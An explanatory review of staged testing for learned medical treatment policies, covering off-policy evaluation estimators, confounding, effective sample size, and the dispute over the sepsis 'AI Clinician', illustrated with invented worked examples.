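# Staged testing of AI treatment policies, from past patient records to live trials

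## What a learned treatment policy is and how its testing is staged

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment decision and applies again each time the condition changes. Doctors have always used such rules, some written in hospital protocols and some unwritten. A *learned* treatment policy is one that a computer program has derived from data. It takes in the patient's latest measurements and returns a decision, such as a dose of insulin or of a drug that raises blood pressure. Most learned policies come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects are delayed. Researchers have built them for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, chemotherapy and diabetes, though Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, judges most of the reported progress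 to be far from routine use. A trained policy goes through a series of tests, which starts with past patient records and may end with a machine that delivers the drug on its own.

### Two doses to choose

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021, almost a third of all deaths that year. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure falls so far that the organs get too little blood. Clinicians treat it mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and vasopressors (usually norepinephrine first), which tighten the blood vessels. Excess fluid seeps into the tissues and can injure the organs, while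 a vasopressor given to a patient with too little fluid may raise the measured blood pressure but worsen flow through the smallest vessels.

It is still unclear how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and in what order. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes international treatment guidelines, suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult, and then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. It rates the certainty of the evidence as low for the volume and very low for the order. After that, it accepts giving further fluid either generously or sparingly. The two randomised trials that Hamadtalla and colleagues reviewed compared early vasopressors and less fluid with later vasopressors and more fluid. By the end of the first day, the fluid given to the two groups differed by between 1.1 and 2.1 litres,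 and neither trial found a difference in its main patient outcome. Competent doctors can therefore treat the same patient differently from hour to hour. This variation is much of the reason researchers apply machine learning to sepsis, since the records cover many patients and many different treatments, with a known outcome for each patient.

In the diabetes example, the treatment is insulin, which lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes must take it because their bodies make little or none. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sets a target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L), in which most adults should spend more than 70% of their time. They should spend less than 4% of it below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. Dosing is hard because too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over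 years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, within hours. A severe episode of hypoglycaemia can leave a patient too confused to find sugar without help.

The two problems also differ in how soon a decision can be judged. A glucose sensor shows the effect of a dose the same evening. In sepsis, the outcome that matters is survival, which is known only days or weeks later, after dozens of decisions have contributed to it.

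### State, action, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning describes both problems in the same terms. The *state* is the information the program has about the patient when it makes a decision, and the *action* is whatever it can choose. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens next. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward over the whole course of treatment. For sepsis, *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes the state as vital signs, laboratory results and the patient's age and sex, and the action as a dose of fluid and vasopressor. The reward might combine small rewards for an improving severity score with a large one for survival.

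In a simplified example with invented numbers, a hospital patient has a glucose of 220 mg/dL before supper, and the program may give 0, 4 or 8 units of insulin. The designers award 1 point if the next reading falls in the target band and 0 if it is too high. If it is too low, they subtract a penalty whose size they have to choose.

| Dose | Chance in range | Chance too high | Chance too low | Average reward, penalty 5 | Average reward, penalty 1 |
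|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 units | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 8 units | 75% | 10% | 15% | 0.00 | 0.60 |

With a penalty of 5, the best policy gives 4 units. With a penalty of 1, it gives 8 units, and about one patient in seven becomes hypoglycaemic. The patient and the drug are the same in both columns. Zhao argues that when modest changes to the reward produce a very different policy, researchers have found a problem with their specification and should not declare any policy the best. Zhao also warns against expressing an absolute clinical prohibition as a very large penalty, because an optimiser can still violate it if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere.

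A real policy has to account for effects beyond the next reading, since insulin given at supper may still be working at bedtime. The usual mathematics represents these effects with a probability p(s′, r | s, a), the chance that the patient moves to state s′ and earns reward r after action a in state s. It assumes that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history (the Markov property). This assumption is shaky for patients. The recorded state omits much of what a nurse or doctor could see at the bedside, and as Zhao points out, a recorded "action" may be an order that nobody carried out.

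Most medical AI consists of predictors, which have the more modest aim of estimating who has sepsis, who will return to hospital or where a patient's glucose will be in half an hour. Perera and colleagues contrast "what will happen" with "what should be done". The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early predictor by Celi and colleagues, who used the first day's data from 3,014 intensive-care patients on vasopressors to forecast their fluid needs on the second day. The best version was right 77.8% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not show whether the fluid helped the patients.

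This difference makes a policy harder to test. Testers can check a predictor against old records by comparing its forecast with what happened, but the records don't provide a similar check for a policy. If the program would have given one litre and the doctor gave two, the record shows only what followed the two litres. Once a policy is in use, its doses also change the condition of the patients it goes on to treat, so accuracy on past patients gives limited assurance about future ones.

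### Why the learning happens offline

A program that learns a board game by trial and error loses many thousands of games. That many failures would be unacceptable with septic patients, so developers nearly always train treatment policies *offline*, from a fixed set of records, without letting the program try doses itself. The AI Clinician, a sepsis policy from 2018, learned from intensive-care records in this way. The exceptions are settings where mistakes do little harm. Zhao cites HeartSteps, a project on phone prompts for physical activity, where researchers could randomise the messages repeatedly because a bad one causes little more than brief irritation.

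Offline learning avoids experimenting on patients, but the program can learn only from the treatments clinicians chose. Their pattern of treatment is called the *behaviour policy*, and it is not random. Hamadtalla and colleagues note that the sickest patients receive vasopressors soonest, so early vasopressors are associated with death in raw records, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the drug. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences in how sick patients were. Among the observational studies in their review, four linked earlier vasopressors to lower mortality, one linked them to higher mortality and three found no association. One would expect roughly this disagreement if adjustment succeeds in some datasets and fails in others.

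Sparse data are a separate problem, because a learned policy may recommend an unusual treatment exactly where the records contain the fewest examples of it. Even a database of millions of records can hold almost no instances of a rare action in a rare state. Newer algorithms such as conservative Q-learning assign lower values to actions that seldom appear in the records. Zhao accepts that this curbs wild extrapolation but denies that it certifies clinical safety. The algorithm cannot account for a variable that no one recorded, however heavily it penalises rare actions.

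### The stages, and who may act

The tests that follow training differ mainly in whether they use past or live data and in who has the authority to act on the program's output (nobody, a clinician or the system itself).

| Stage | Data | Who may act on the output | What the stage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation from past records | Past | Nobody | An estimate of how patients would have fared |
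| Simulated patients | Artificial, from models of the body | Nobody | Consequences for the policy's own decisions, inside the model |
| Silent mode (output hidden from staff) | Live | Nobody | Current patients and real data feeds |
| Advice to clinicians | Live | A clinician | People's reactions to the advice |
| Randomised trial | Live | A clinician or the system | A fair comparison group |
| Automatic delivery | Live | The system | Treatment without approval of each dose |

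The order of the stages is approximate. A randomised trial is a method of comparison, so it can test an advisory tool as well as an automatic one, and a device maker may run simulations again after a trial goes badly. The risk of harm has a clearer starting point, which is when a clinician first sees the program's output.

What is being tested also changes at that point. In clinician-in-the-loop use, the system recommends and a clinician decides. Patients therefore receive a *joint policy*, which depends on the advice clinicians accept, alter, delay or ignore, and which differs from both the program's policy and the doctor's former habits. Two hospitals could install identical software and end up with different joint policies. In a *closed loop*, the system measures, decides and delivers without a clinician approving each dose, so errors that clinicians would have caught can reach patients.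 Zhao's rule of thumb is that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence should be required.

Zhao divides the same route into six rungs. In the first, *formulation*, clinicians and others check that the states, actions and rewards make medical sense. The second, *identification*, concerns whether the records can support the comparison, given who received which treatment and what is missing. In the third, *estimation*, researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy from records made under the old one. Zhao wants them to use more than one method, report uncertainty honestly and compare the policy with a simple clinical rule. In the fourth, *stress testing*, they vary the reward, the mix of patients and the assumed strength of hidden influences until the policy fails. The fifth, *prospective evaluation*, includes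 silent running, limited advice and controlled trials. The sixth, *lifecycle* evidence, covers monitoring after release, when patients, staff and standards of care begin to differ from those in the trial.

The ladder has finer divisions at the bottom than in the middle, where a silent run and a randomised trial share a rung. It specifies kinds of evidence but no pass mark, so a hospital that adopts it must still write its own stage gates, the conditions a system has to meet before it moves up.

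Zhao's central claim is that a good score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care. One reason is that the estimate inherits every gap in the records. Another is that records of past care can't contain the effects of introducing the policy, such as the burden of extra alerts, the ways staff adapt, and installation mistakes. Taken literally, the claim is slightly too strong. Zhao grants elsewhere in the review that work on past data can expose policies with poor support and identify promising patterns of treatment, and if failing such a test counts against a policy, passing it must count slightly in its favour. The claim seems right as a warning about how authors describe their results, because many papers present a high estimated return as a clinical improvement when it is only an early finding.

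Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) had already proposed testing medical AI in stages in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. Their phases 0 to 4, modelled on drug trials, run from data checks and prototypes through usability tests and small pilots to large trials and surveillance. They added that advisory software, unlike a drug, acts only through someone who has to notice, understand and trust it, so the proper comparison is between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline, covers the stage between silent running and the large trial. It lists what researchers should report when a system's advice first affects a small number of real patients, and it treats the clinicians who use the system as subjects of the study too. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) counted 46 such schemes, mostly for use in research, and found that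 only 11.4% required validation rigorous enough to match the intended use.

### How few systems climb

In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) graded 1,263 studies of AI in adult intensive care, from July 2020 to June 2024, on a nine-level readiness scale that NASA originally devised for its own technology. Of these, 936 (74%) were at level 4 or below, which means a prototype or an early model. Another 302 (24%) had tested a model on data from a setting that was not involved in its development. Only 25 (2%) had connected a model to a working clinical environment. Of those 25, five hid the output from staff, five examined whether the system was feasible in practice, and 15 measured its effectiveness. None had reached level 9, full integration into care.

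Treatment policies had progressed less far toward clinical use than the average study in the review. Of the 40 reinforcement-learning studies, 33 were at the prototype levels, seven had outside validation, and none had entered the clinical workflow. About half of the 25 studies in the review that had reached that stage analysed images or video, a task in which a program identifies what the images show and someone else decides on treatment.

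The 2% figure doesn't measure how many systems would pass if tested, because Berkhout and colleagues counted papers and did not follow individual systems from one level to the next. Early work is also easy to publish, partly because research groups can use public data without having a hospital of their own. Of the studies that developed a model, 46% used versions of a single public database, MIMIC. The review also covers only intensive care, so it leaves out the insulin systems that people wear at home. Still, the share of studies with outside validation rose from 14% to 34% between 2020 and 2024, while the share that went beyond validation rose only from 1% to 3%.

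Some more recent sepsis work follows the same pattern. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a steroid-dosing policy trained on MIMIC records and validated on a second intensive-care database. Both databases contain only past patients' records.

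## How a policy's value is estimated from past patients

Off-policy evaluation uses records of how clinicians treated past patients to estimate a new policy's *value*, the average total reward over a course of treatment. If the reward is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies, as in the worked examples below, the value is the survival rate. Researchers estimate it by reweighting the patients, by modelling what each treatment leads to, or by combining the two.

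### Reweighting the patients

Some past patients happened to receive what the new policy would have chosen. *Importance sampling* counts them more heavily and the others less. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and b(a|s) the probability that clinicians chose it (the behaviour policy). A patient with T treatment decisions gets the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

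A ratio above 1 means that the new policy is more likely than clinicians were to choose the recorded action. A given dose in a given state has the same effects whoever chose it, so the probabilities of those effects cancel and the patient's physiology doesn't appear in the formula.

With n patients, each with weight w and total reward R, the *ordinary* estimator is Σ(w × R) / n. The *weighted* estimator divides by the sum of the weights, giving Σ(w × R) / Σw. Jiang and Li (2015) compare the two in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. The ordinary estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many datasets, but its variance easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The weighted estimator has less variance and is somewhat biased in small samples, but it converges on the right answer as data accumulate.

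In this invented example, clinicians made two decisions for each of six patients, giving a drug with probability 0.5 each time. The new policy would give it with probability 0.9. Each dose given therefore contributes a ratio of 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each dose withheld contributes a ratio of 0.2 (0.1/0.5).

| Patient | First decision | Second decision | w | R (1 = survived) | w × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
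| 1 | Given | Given | 3.24 | 1 | 3.24 |
| 2 | Given | Given | 3.24 | 1 | 3.24 |
| 3 | Given | Withheld | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Withheld | Given | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | Withheld | Withheld | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 6 | Withheld | Withheld | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 7.28 | 4 | 6.88 |

The ordinary estimate is 6.88 / 6, or 115% survival, which is impossible. The weighted estimate is 6.88 / 7.28, or 95%. If patient 2 had died, the weighted estimate would have been 3.64 / 7.28, or 50%, so that one death would lower the estimate by about 45 percentage points.

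The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this fragility as a number of patients. It equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as one patient's weight dominates. Here it is 7.28² / 21.26, or about 2.5 of the six patients.

Some versions of both estimators multiply each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, so later decisions don't affect the weight given to earlier rewards. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares these versions with the whole-course ones. The former help with glucose control, where each reading can produce a reward. When the only reward is survival at the end, that reward is still multiplied by every ratio.

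### How quickly the patients run out

Many learned policies always pick the same action in a given state. If a patient's clinician chose a different action even once, one of the ratios in that patient's product is zero, so the patient gets zero weight in the estimate.

Suppose clinicians pick the policy's action with probability 0.7 at each step. Over 10 steps, about 28 of 1,000 patients would match the policy at every step (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If 80% of them survived, the 95% interval would run from roughly 65% to 95%, too wide to detect a policy that saves five more patients in a hundred. Three days split into four-hour blocks make 18 steps, which leaves about 1.6 matching patients in 1,000 (0.7¹⁸ ≈ 0.0016). The outcomes of the other 998 or so don't affect the estimate. Each matching patient has a weight of 614. If exactly one patient matches and survives, the ordinary estimate is 61% survival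 and the weighted estimate is 100%. If that patient dies, both are zero. About one in five samples of 1,000 patients would contain no match.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found much the same in real sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. They call this count the effective sample size; the formula above can only give the same number or a smaller one. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. The matching patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 for the whole group, because in a short stay the clinicians' decisions have fewer chances to differ from the policy's. One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all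 the others, because the patients who had received neither fluid nor vasopressors were less ill, and the records held too few severely ill, untreated patients to correct the estimate.

Factors other than long courses can also shrink the effective sample size. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied the choice of clot-preventing drugs after a stroke in 44,894 patients, with two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients, largely because clinicians used the six options unequally, giving one to 59% of patients and another to under 2%. In an extreme case, from *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a policy of random treatment had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 because one patient held 494 of the 500 units of weight.

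A common remedy is to *soften* the policy, so that it picks its preferred action with probability 1 − ε and something else the rest of the time. In the 10-step example with two possible actions, an ε of 0.01 raises the effective sample size only from 28 to about 34. An ε of 0.1 raises it to about 175, but the softened policy then follows the original recommendations through all ten steps only 35% of the time, so the estimate describes a noticeably different policy from the one a hospital would install. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) makes this trade-off explicit when selecting policies, by discarding any candidate that another beats on both estimated value and effective sample size and choosing among the rest.

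### Fitted Q evaluation

The reweighting methods need patients whose whole course of treatment matches the new policy's choices. *Fitted Q evaluation*, which first appeared in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), splits each course into single steps and learns from all of them. It estimates a function Q(s, a), the expected total reward if a patient in state s receives action a now and is treated under the new policy from then on.

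1. Set Q to zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, compute a target: r plus the average of Q in s′ over the actions the new policy would choose there. (Most versions multiply the second part by a discount slightly below 1.)
3. Fit a regression that predicts the target from s and a, and make it the new Q.
4. Repeat, so that each round looks one step further ahead.
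5. Average Q over the patients' first states, using the new policy's actions.

Suppose the policy gives every patient a drug at each of two decisions. In the records, 80% of patients who received the first dose became stable and 20% stayed unstable. Among patients given the drug at the second decision, 95% of the stable ones and 60% of the unstable ones survived. The estimated survival rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 88%. The survival rates for the second decision can come partly from patients who missed the first dose, whom importance sampling would have excluded. The method therefore depends on the state containing everything relevant about the past. If unstable patients who have already had the drug respond worse to more of it, and the state omits the earlier dose, then 88% is too high.

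Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the gain in terms of coverage. The records must contain the states and actions that the new policy would reach, but they needn't contain its complete sequences. However, a wrong model can cause severe bias. Jiang and Xie cite a proof that fitted Q evaluation can diverge, meaning its estimates never settle, even with unlimited data and a model class that contains the true Q. Each round fits a target built from the previous round's answer, so the model class must also be able to represent every intermediate target. A more flexible model may satisfy this condition less well than a simpler one, so adding flexibility, the usual remedy for a poor fit, may not help.

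Jiang and Li add that researchers generally can't measure this bias from the data, though it is sometimes visible anyway. In a related approach, Gottesman and colleagues also built a model of how patients move between states and used it to compute the policy's value. They got about 70, on a scale where 50 meant that nobody died, for stays of normal length.

Researchers need to fit this Q separately from the one the learning algorithm produced in training. The training Q tends to be too high because the algorithm picks actions whose values it has overestimated. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that estimates taken directly from the training Q were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation.

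### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct the model's errors. For a single decision the formula is

V̂(s) + [π(a|s) / b(a|s)] × (r − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂ is the model's prediction for the recorded action and V̂ is its prediction for the new policy. Suppose a model predicts 80% survival with a drug that the policy always gives and clinicians gave half the time. Of ten patients, five received it and three of those survived. The five untreated patients each count as 0.8. Each treated survivor counts as 0.8 + 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 1.2, and each treated death as 0.8 + 2 × (0 − 0.8), or −0.8. The average is 0.6, so the data have corrected the optimistic model to the survival rate of the treated patients.

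Jiang and Li extended this to sequences by applying the correction at every step, working back from the last. The method is called doubly robust because, in large samples, its estimate is unbiased if either the clinicians' probabilities or the outcome model is right. A good outcome model also lowers the variance, because the weights then multiply only small errors. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, added a version with normalised weights, which reduces variance further but introduces some bias.

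| Method | What has to be right | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | Clinicians' probabilities | None | Very high over many steps |
| Weighted importance sampling | Clinicians' probabilities | Some in small samples | Lower, but still high over many steps |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Outcome model | Hard to measure if the model is wrong | Low |
| Doubly robust | Either of the two | None in large samples | Low with a good model and moderate weights |

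The combined method can do worse than either of its parts. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) trained 96 policies in a simple sepsis simulator, where they could compute each policy's true value, and checked how well each estimator ranked the policies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, fitted Q evaluation scored 0.89, weighted importance sampling 0.74 and the weighted doubly robust estimator 0.64. Fitted Q evaluation takes far more computing than weighted importance sampling because it needs a new series of models for every policy. They therefore suggest screening policies with weighted importance sampling and running fitted Q evaluation only on those that pass. However, the test conditions were favorable, with 10,000 simulated patients treated at random and no hidden factors influencing who received which treatment.

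### What every estimate assumes

*Overlap* means that clinicians sometimes chose each action the new policy would choose, in the same kind of patient. In *DeepEN*, a study of tube feeding in intensive care, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined 64 combinations of calories, protein and water, but found only 51 in the records and restricted the policy to those. That is a sensible minimum, but a combination that appears in the records may never appear among patients with kidney failure, for example. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses a low ratio of effective to actual sample size as a warning that overlap has nearly failed.

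The importance weights also require a correct b. Nobody knows the clinicians' true probabilities, so researchers estimate them by counting how often each action occurred in each state or by training a classifier to predict the action. Errors in these estimates multiply from step to step. If clinicians chose the recorded action for patients over 80 with probability 0.7 at each of ten steps, but the classifier estimates 0.6, those patients' weights will be 4.7 times too large.

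The hardest assumption to defend is *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that nothing missing from the record influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the invented records below, a drug lowers the death rate in both mild and severe cases, and clinicians give it mostly to severe cases.

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
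| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The death rate would be 24% if everyone were treated and 30% if no one were. If the record includes severity, importance sampling recovers the 24% by giving treated mild patients a weight of 1 / 0.2, or 5, and treated severe patients a weight of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If the record omits severity, every treated patient gets a weight of 2. The estimated death rate is then 33.6% for treating everyone and 18% for treating no one, so a drug that reduces deaths appears to increase them.

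Gottesman and colleagues saw a related error in practice. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, nearly all of whom had received aggressive treatment and many of whom had died. No statistical test can establish that the record contains every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians what they look at when choosing a treatment.

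Informal tests have the same weakness. Some studies plot the death rate against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given, and count it as support for the policy if the death rate is lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for a random policy and for one that never treats. Tan and colleagues included a random policy as a control and found no such association for it, so their result is less likely to be purely an artefact. The control can't rule out that some patients were too ill to be fed as recommended, for reasons missing from the record.

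### Why agreement between estimators is weak evidence

Estimators can agree and still all be wrong, though researchers often report several and take agreement as reassurance. In the example with severity omitted, weighted importance sampling gives 33.6% mortality for treating everyone. So does fitted Q evaluation, which here just averages the outcomes of treated patients. The doubly robust estimator starts from that figure and makes no correction. All three are wrong by the same amount because they use the same incomplete record. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the error either. It is 500 of 1,000 for the wrong estimate and only 320 for the right one, whose weights are less equal. Zhao therefore treats agreement as a diagnostic, because disagreement shows that something is wrong with at least one model, but agreement doesn't test the assumptions the models share.

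Sensitivity analysis is more informative because it measures how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the result. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) computes upper and lower bounds on a policy's value for a given strength of hidden influence. The method works best when the influence affects mainly one decision in the sequence. If the bounds for two policies don't overlap, researchers can still choose between them.

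Passing one such check is not enough. In Rhee's stroke study, fitted Q evaluation estimated that the learned policy would do better than the physicians (p = 0.0002). By Rhee's approximate calculation, an unrecorded factor would have needed about an eighteenfold association with both treatment and outcome to account for the gain. But the reward was based on disability three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that the patient's initial condition predicted, the gain shrank by three-quarters, to a level that chance could easily produce. In principle, the subtraction should not change the difference between two policies, since both start from the same patients. The large drop suggests that the original estimate had counted differences in severity as benefits of the policy, although retraining on the new reward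 may also have contributed. The adjustment could have removed some genuine benefit too, but Rhee estimates no more than 27%.

### A pipeline designed around evaluation

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, tried to prevent overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluation from the start. Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete salt and water, and doctors use them to clear fluid from the lungs. The team's pipeline, PROP-RL, learned a policy for deciding each day, for up to eight days, whether to give a patient one. The data came from 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine by patients who needed oxygen. The team used stays from 2015 to 2018 for development and held back those from 2019 for testing.

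The team compared many ways of grouping patients into states, scored each candidate policy on ten random splits of the development data, and rejected any whose effective sample size fell below 10% of the validation set. They also had the policy defer to clinicians in states where the choice seemed to make little difference. Deferring does much to keep the effective sample size up, because where the policy defers, π equals b, so the ratio is 1 and the patient's weight doesn't change.

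The final policy had 60 states. It deferred in 36, recommended the clinicians' majority choice in 22 and went against the majority in two. The effective sample size was 3,168 of 6,805 test stays, a much larger share than in the sepsis example. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, but the 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two states where the policy went against the majority, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

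When Lee and colleagues removed the deferral step, no policy reached the 10% cutoff. When they kept it but used a single split of the records and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than under the clinicians' own decisions. An unlucky split of the same records can evidently make the result appear harmful when it would otherwise appear to be an improvement.

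One of their checks is weaker than it looks. They estimated mortality under the clinicians' own policy and found that it matched the recorded 6.2%. They list the estimate's effective sample size as the full 6,805, which implies equal weights. With equal weights, the estimate has to equal the raw death rate.

Confounding remains the main doubt, especially in the two divergent states. Patients in those states were somewhat older, with mild kidney impairment, and clinicians gave them the diuretic only about a third of the time, whereas the policy always gives it. If clinicians held back from the frailest patients for reasons the record omits, the treated patients were healthier and the drug would look better than it is. Three other estimators also showed improvements, but that doesn't rule out confounding. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may remain and describe retrospective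 evaluation as a preliminary way to find policies worth a prospective study.

### What past records can decide

The most dependable use of this stage is to reject policies that the data can't support. When the effective sample size is tiny, an importance-sampling estimate in the policy's favour carries almost no information, and any other estimate relies on a model to fill the gap, though the policy may still be good. Rhee's checklist, like PROP-RL, sets the minimum effective sample size at 10% of the sample. This threshold is a convention, and it amounts to 50 patients in a dataset of 500 but about 4,500 in the stroke registry, so a stage gate would do better to specify the width of the estimate's interval as well.

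Developers can also restrict themselves to policies that they can evaluate from the records. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) use a decision tree to identify the treatments that clinicians most often chose for each kind of patient, and build policies only from those. In rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, these policies had higher estimated values on average than current practice, while the estimates for policies from reinforcement learning varied too widely to be very useful. This approach cannot discover treatments that nobody tried, which could not be validated from past records anyway.

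Researchers can also use past records to compare formulations of the problem with little computing and without exposing patients to untested treatments. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, which is reason enough to distrust that grouping. In another test, their program could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator. It did so far more often than clinicians because it had no other way to help the very ill. The excess disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. Rhee's comparison of five algorithms and 14 reward designs took about 350 hours on one graphics processor.

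## What tests on past records found and missed in sepsis

The AI Clinician is the best-known learned policy for sepsis and the one outsiders have criticised in most detail. Its flaws matter for other systems too because, as *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) points out, later sepsis work has consistently used the same data and problem definition.

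### How the AI Clinician was built

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston teaching hospital. They trained candidate treatment policies on 80% of the admissions and used the other 20% to choose one. They then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive-care units across the United States.

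Each patient's data covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, split into four-hour steps described by 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar condition, which served as the states. An action combined the total fluid given in the four hours with the highest vasopressor dose. Fluid and vasopressor doses each had five levels (none, plus four ranges that each covered a quarter of the doses clinicians had given), which makes 25 possible actions.

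The program counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action, ignoring any movement seen fewer than five times. From these counts it calculated which action in each state had the best expected result. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. A discount of 0.99 per step made a late reward count slightly less than an early one.

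Different clusterings produced different policies, so the team built 500 policies, estimated the value of each with weighted importance sampling, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. In the second database, where the outcome was survival to hospital discharge, the median estimate was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones, but Gottesman and colleagues showed that even a random policy can produce this pattern.

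### What a value of 84.5 would mean

The values are easier to judge as death rates. The discounted reward for an 18-step course is 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3, if the patient survives and −84.3 if the patient dies. The clinicians' 56.9 therefore corresponds to a mortality of about 16%, and the recorded hospital mortality was 16.4%, so the conversion seems sound. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of zero. If the typical course had 14 steps, the policy's mortality would be about 2%.

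No treatment for sepsis comes near an effect of that size. The estimates are also suspicious because their lower quartile was 84.3, exactly the return for one patient who survives an 18-step course. Komorowski and colleagues repeated the evaluation with slow laboratory results moved four hours later, because the program had been using results before clinicians could have seen them. The median was then 85.1 and the upper quartile 86.0, which match single survivors of 17-step and 16-step courses. The most likely explanation is that a few patients, all of whom survived, carried nearly all the weight. The researchers had softened the policy by only 1%, which does little to spread the weight across patients. An estimate that rests on a few survivors would stay near its ceiling whether or not the delay mattered, so the repeated evaluation is less reassuring than it seems.

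### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs had scored higher than clinicians in most of the 500 models. The designers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explained that only the healthiest patients count towards the zero-drug policy's score, as Gottesman and colleagues had said of a similar result. They argued that this had not inflated their own policy's score, because their policy gives more vasopressor than clinicians do. Their explanation of the zero-drug result is right, but it means that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. The AI Clinician's score would also be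 too high if the patients whose whole course of treatment matched its recommendations were less ill than the rest.

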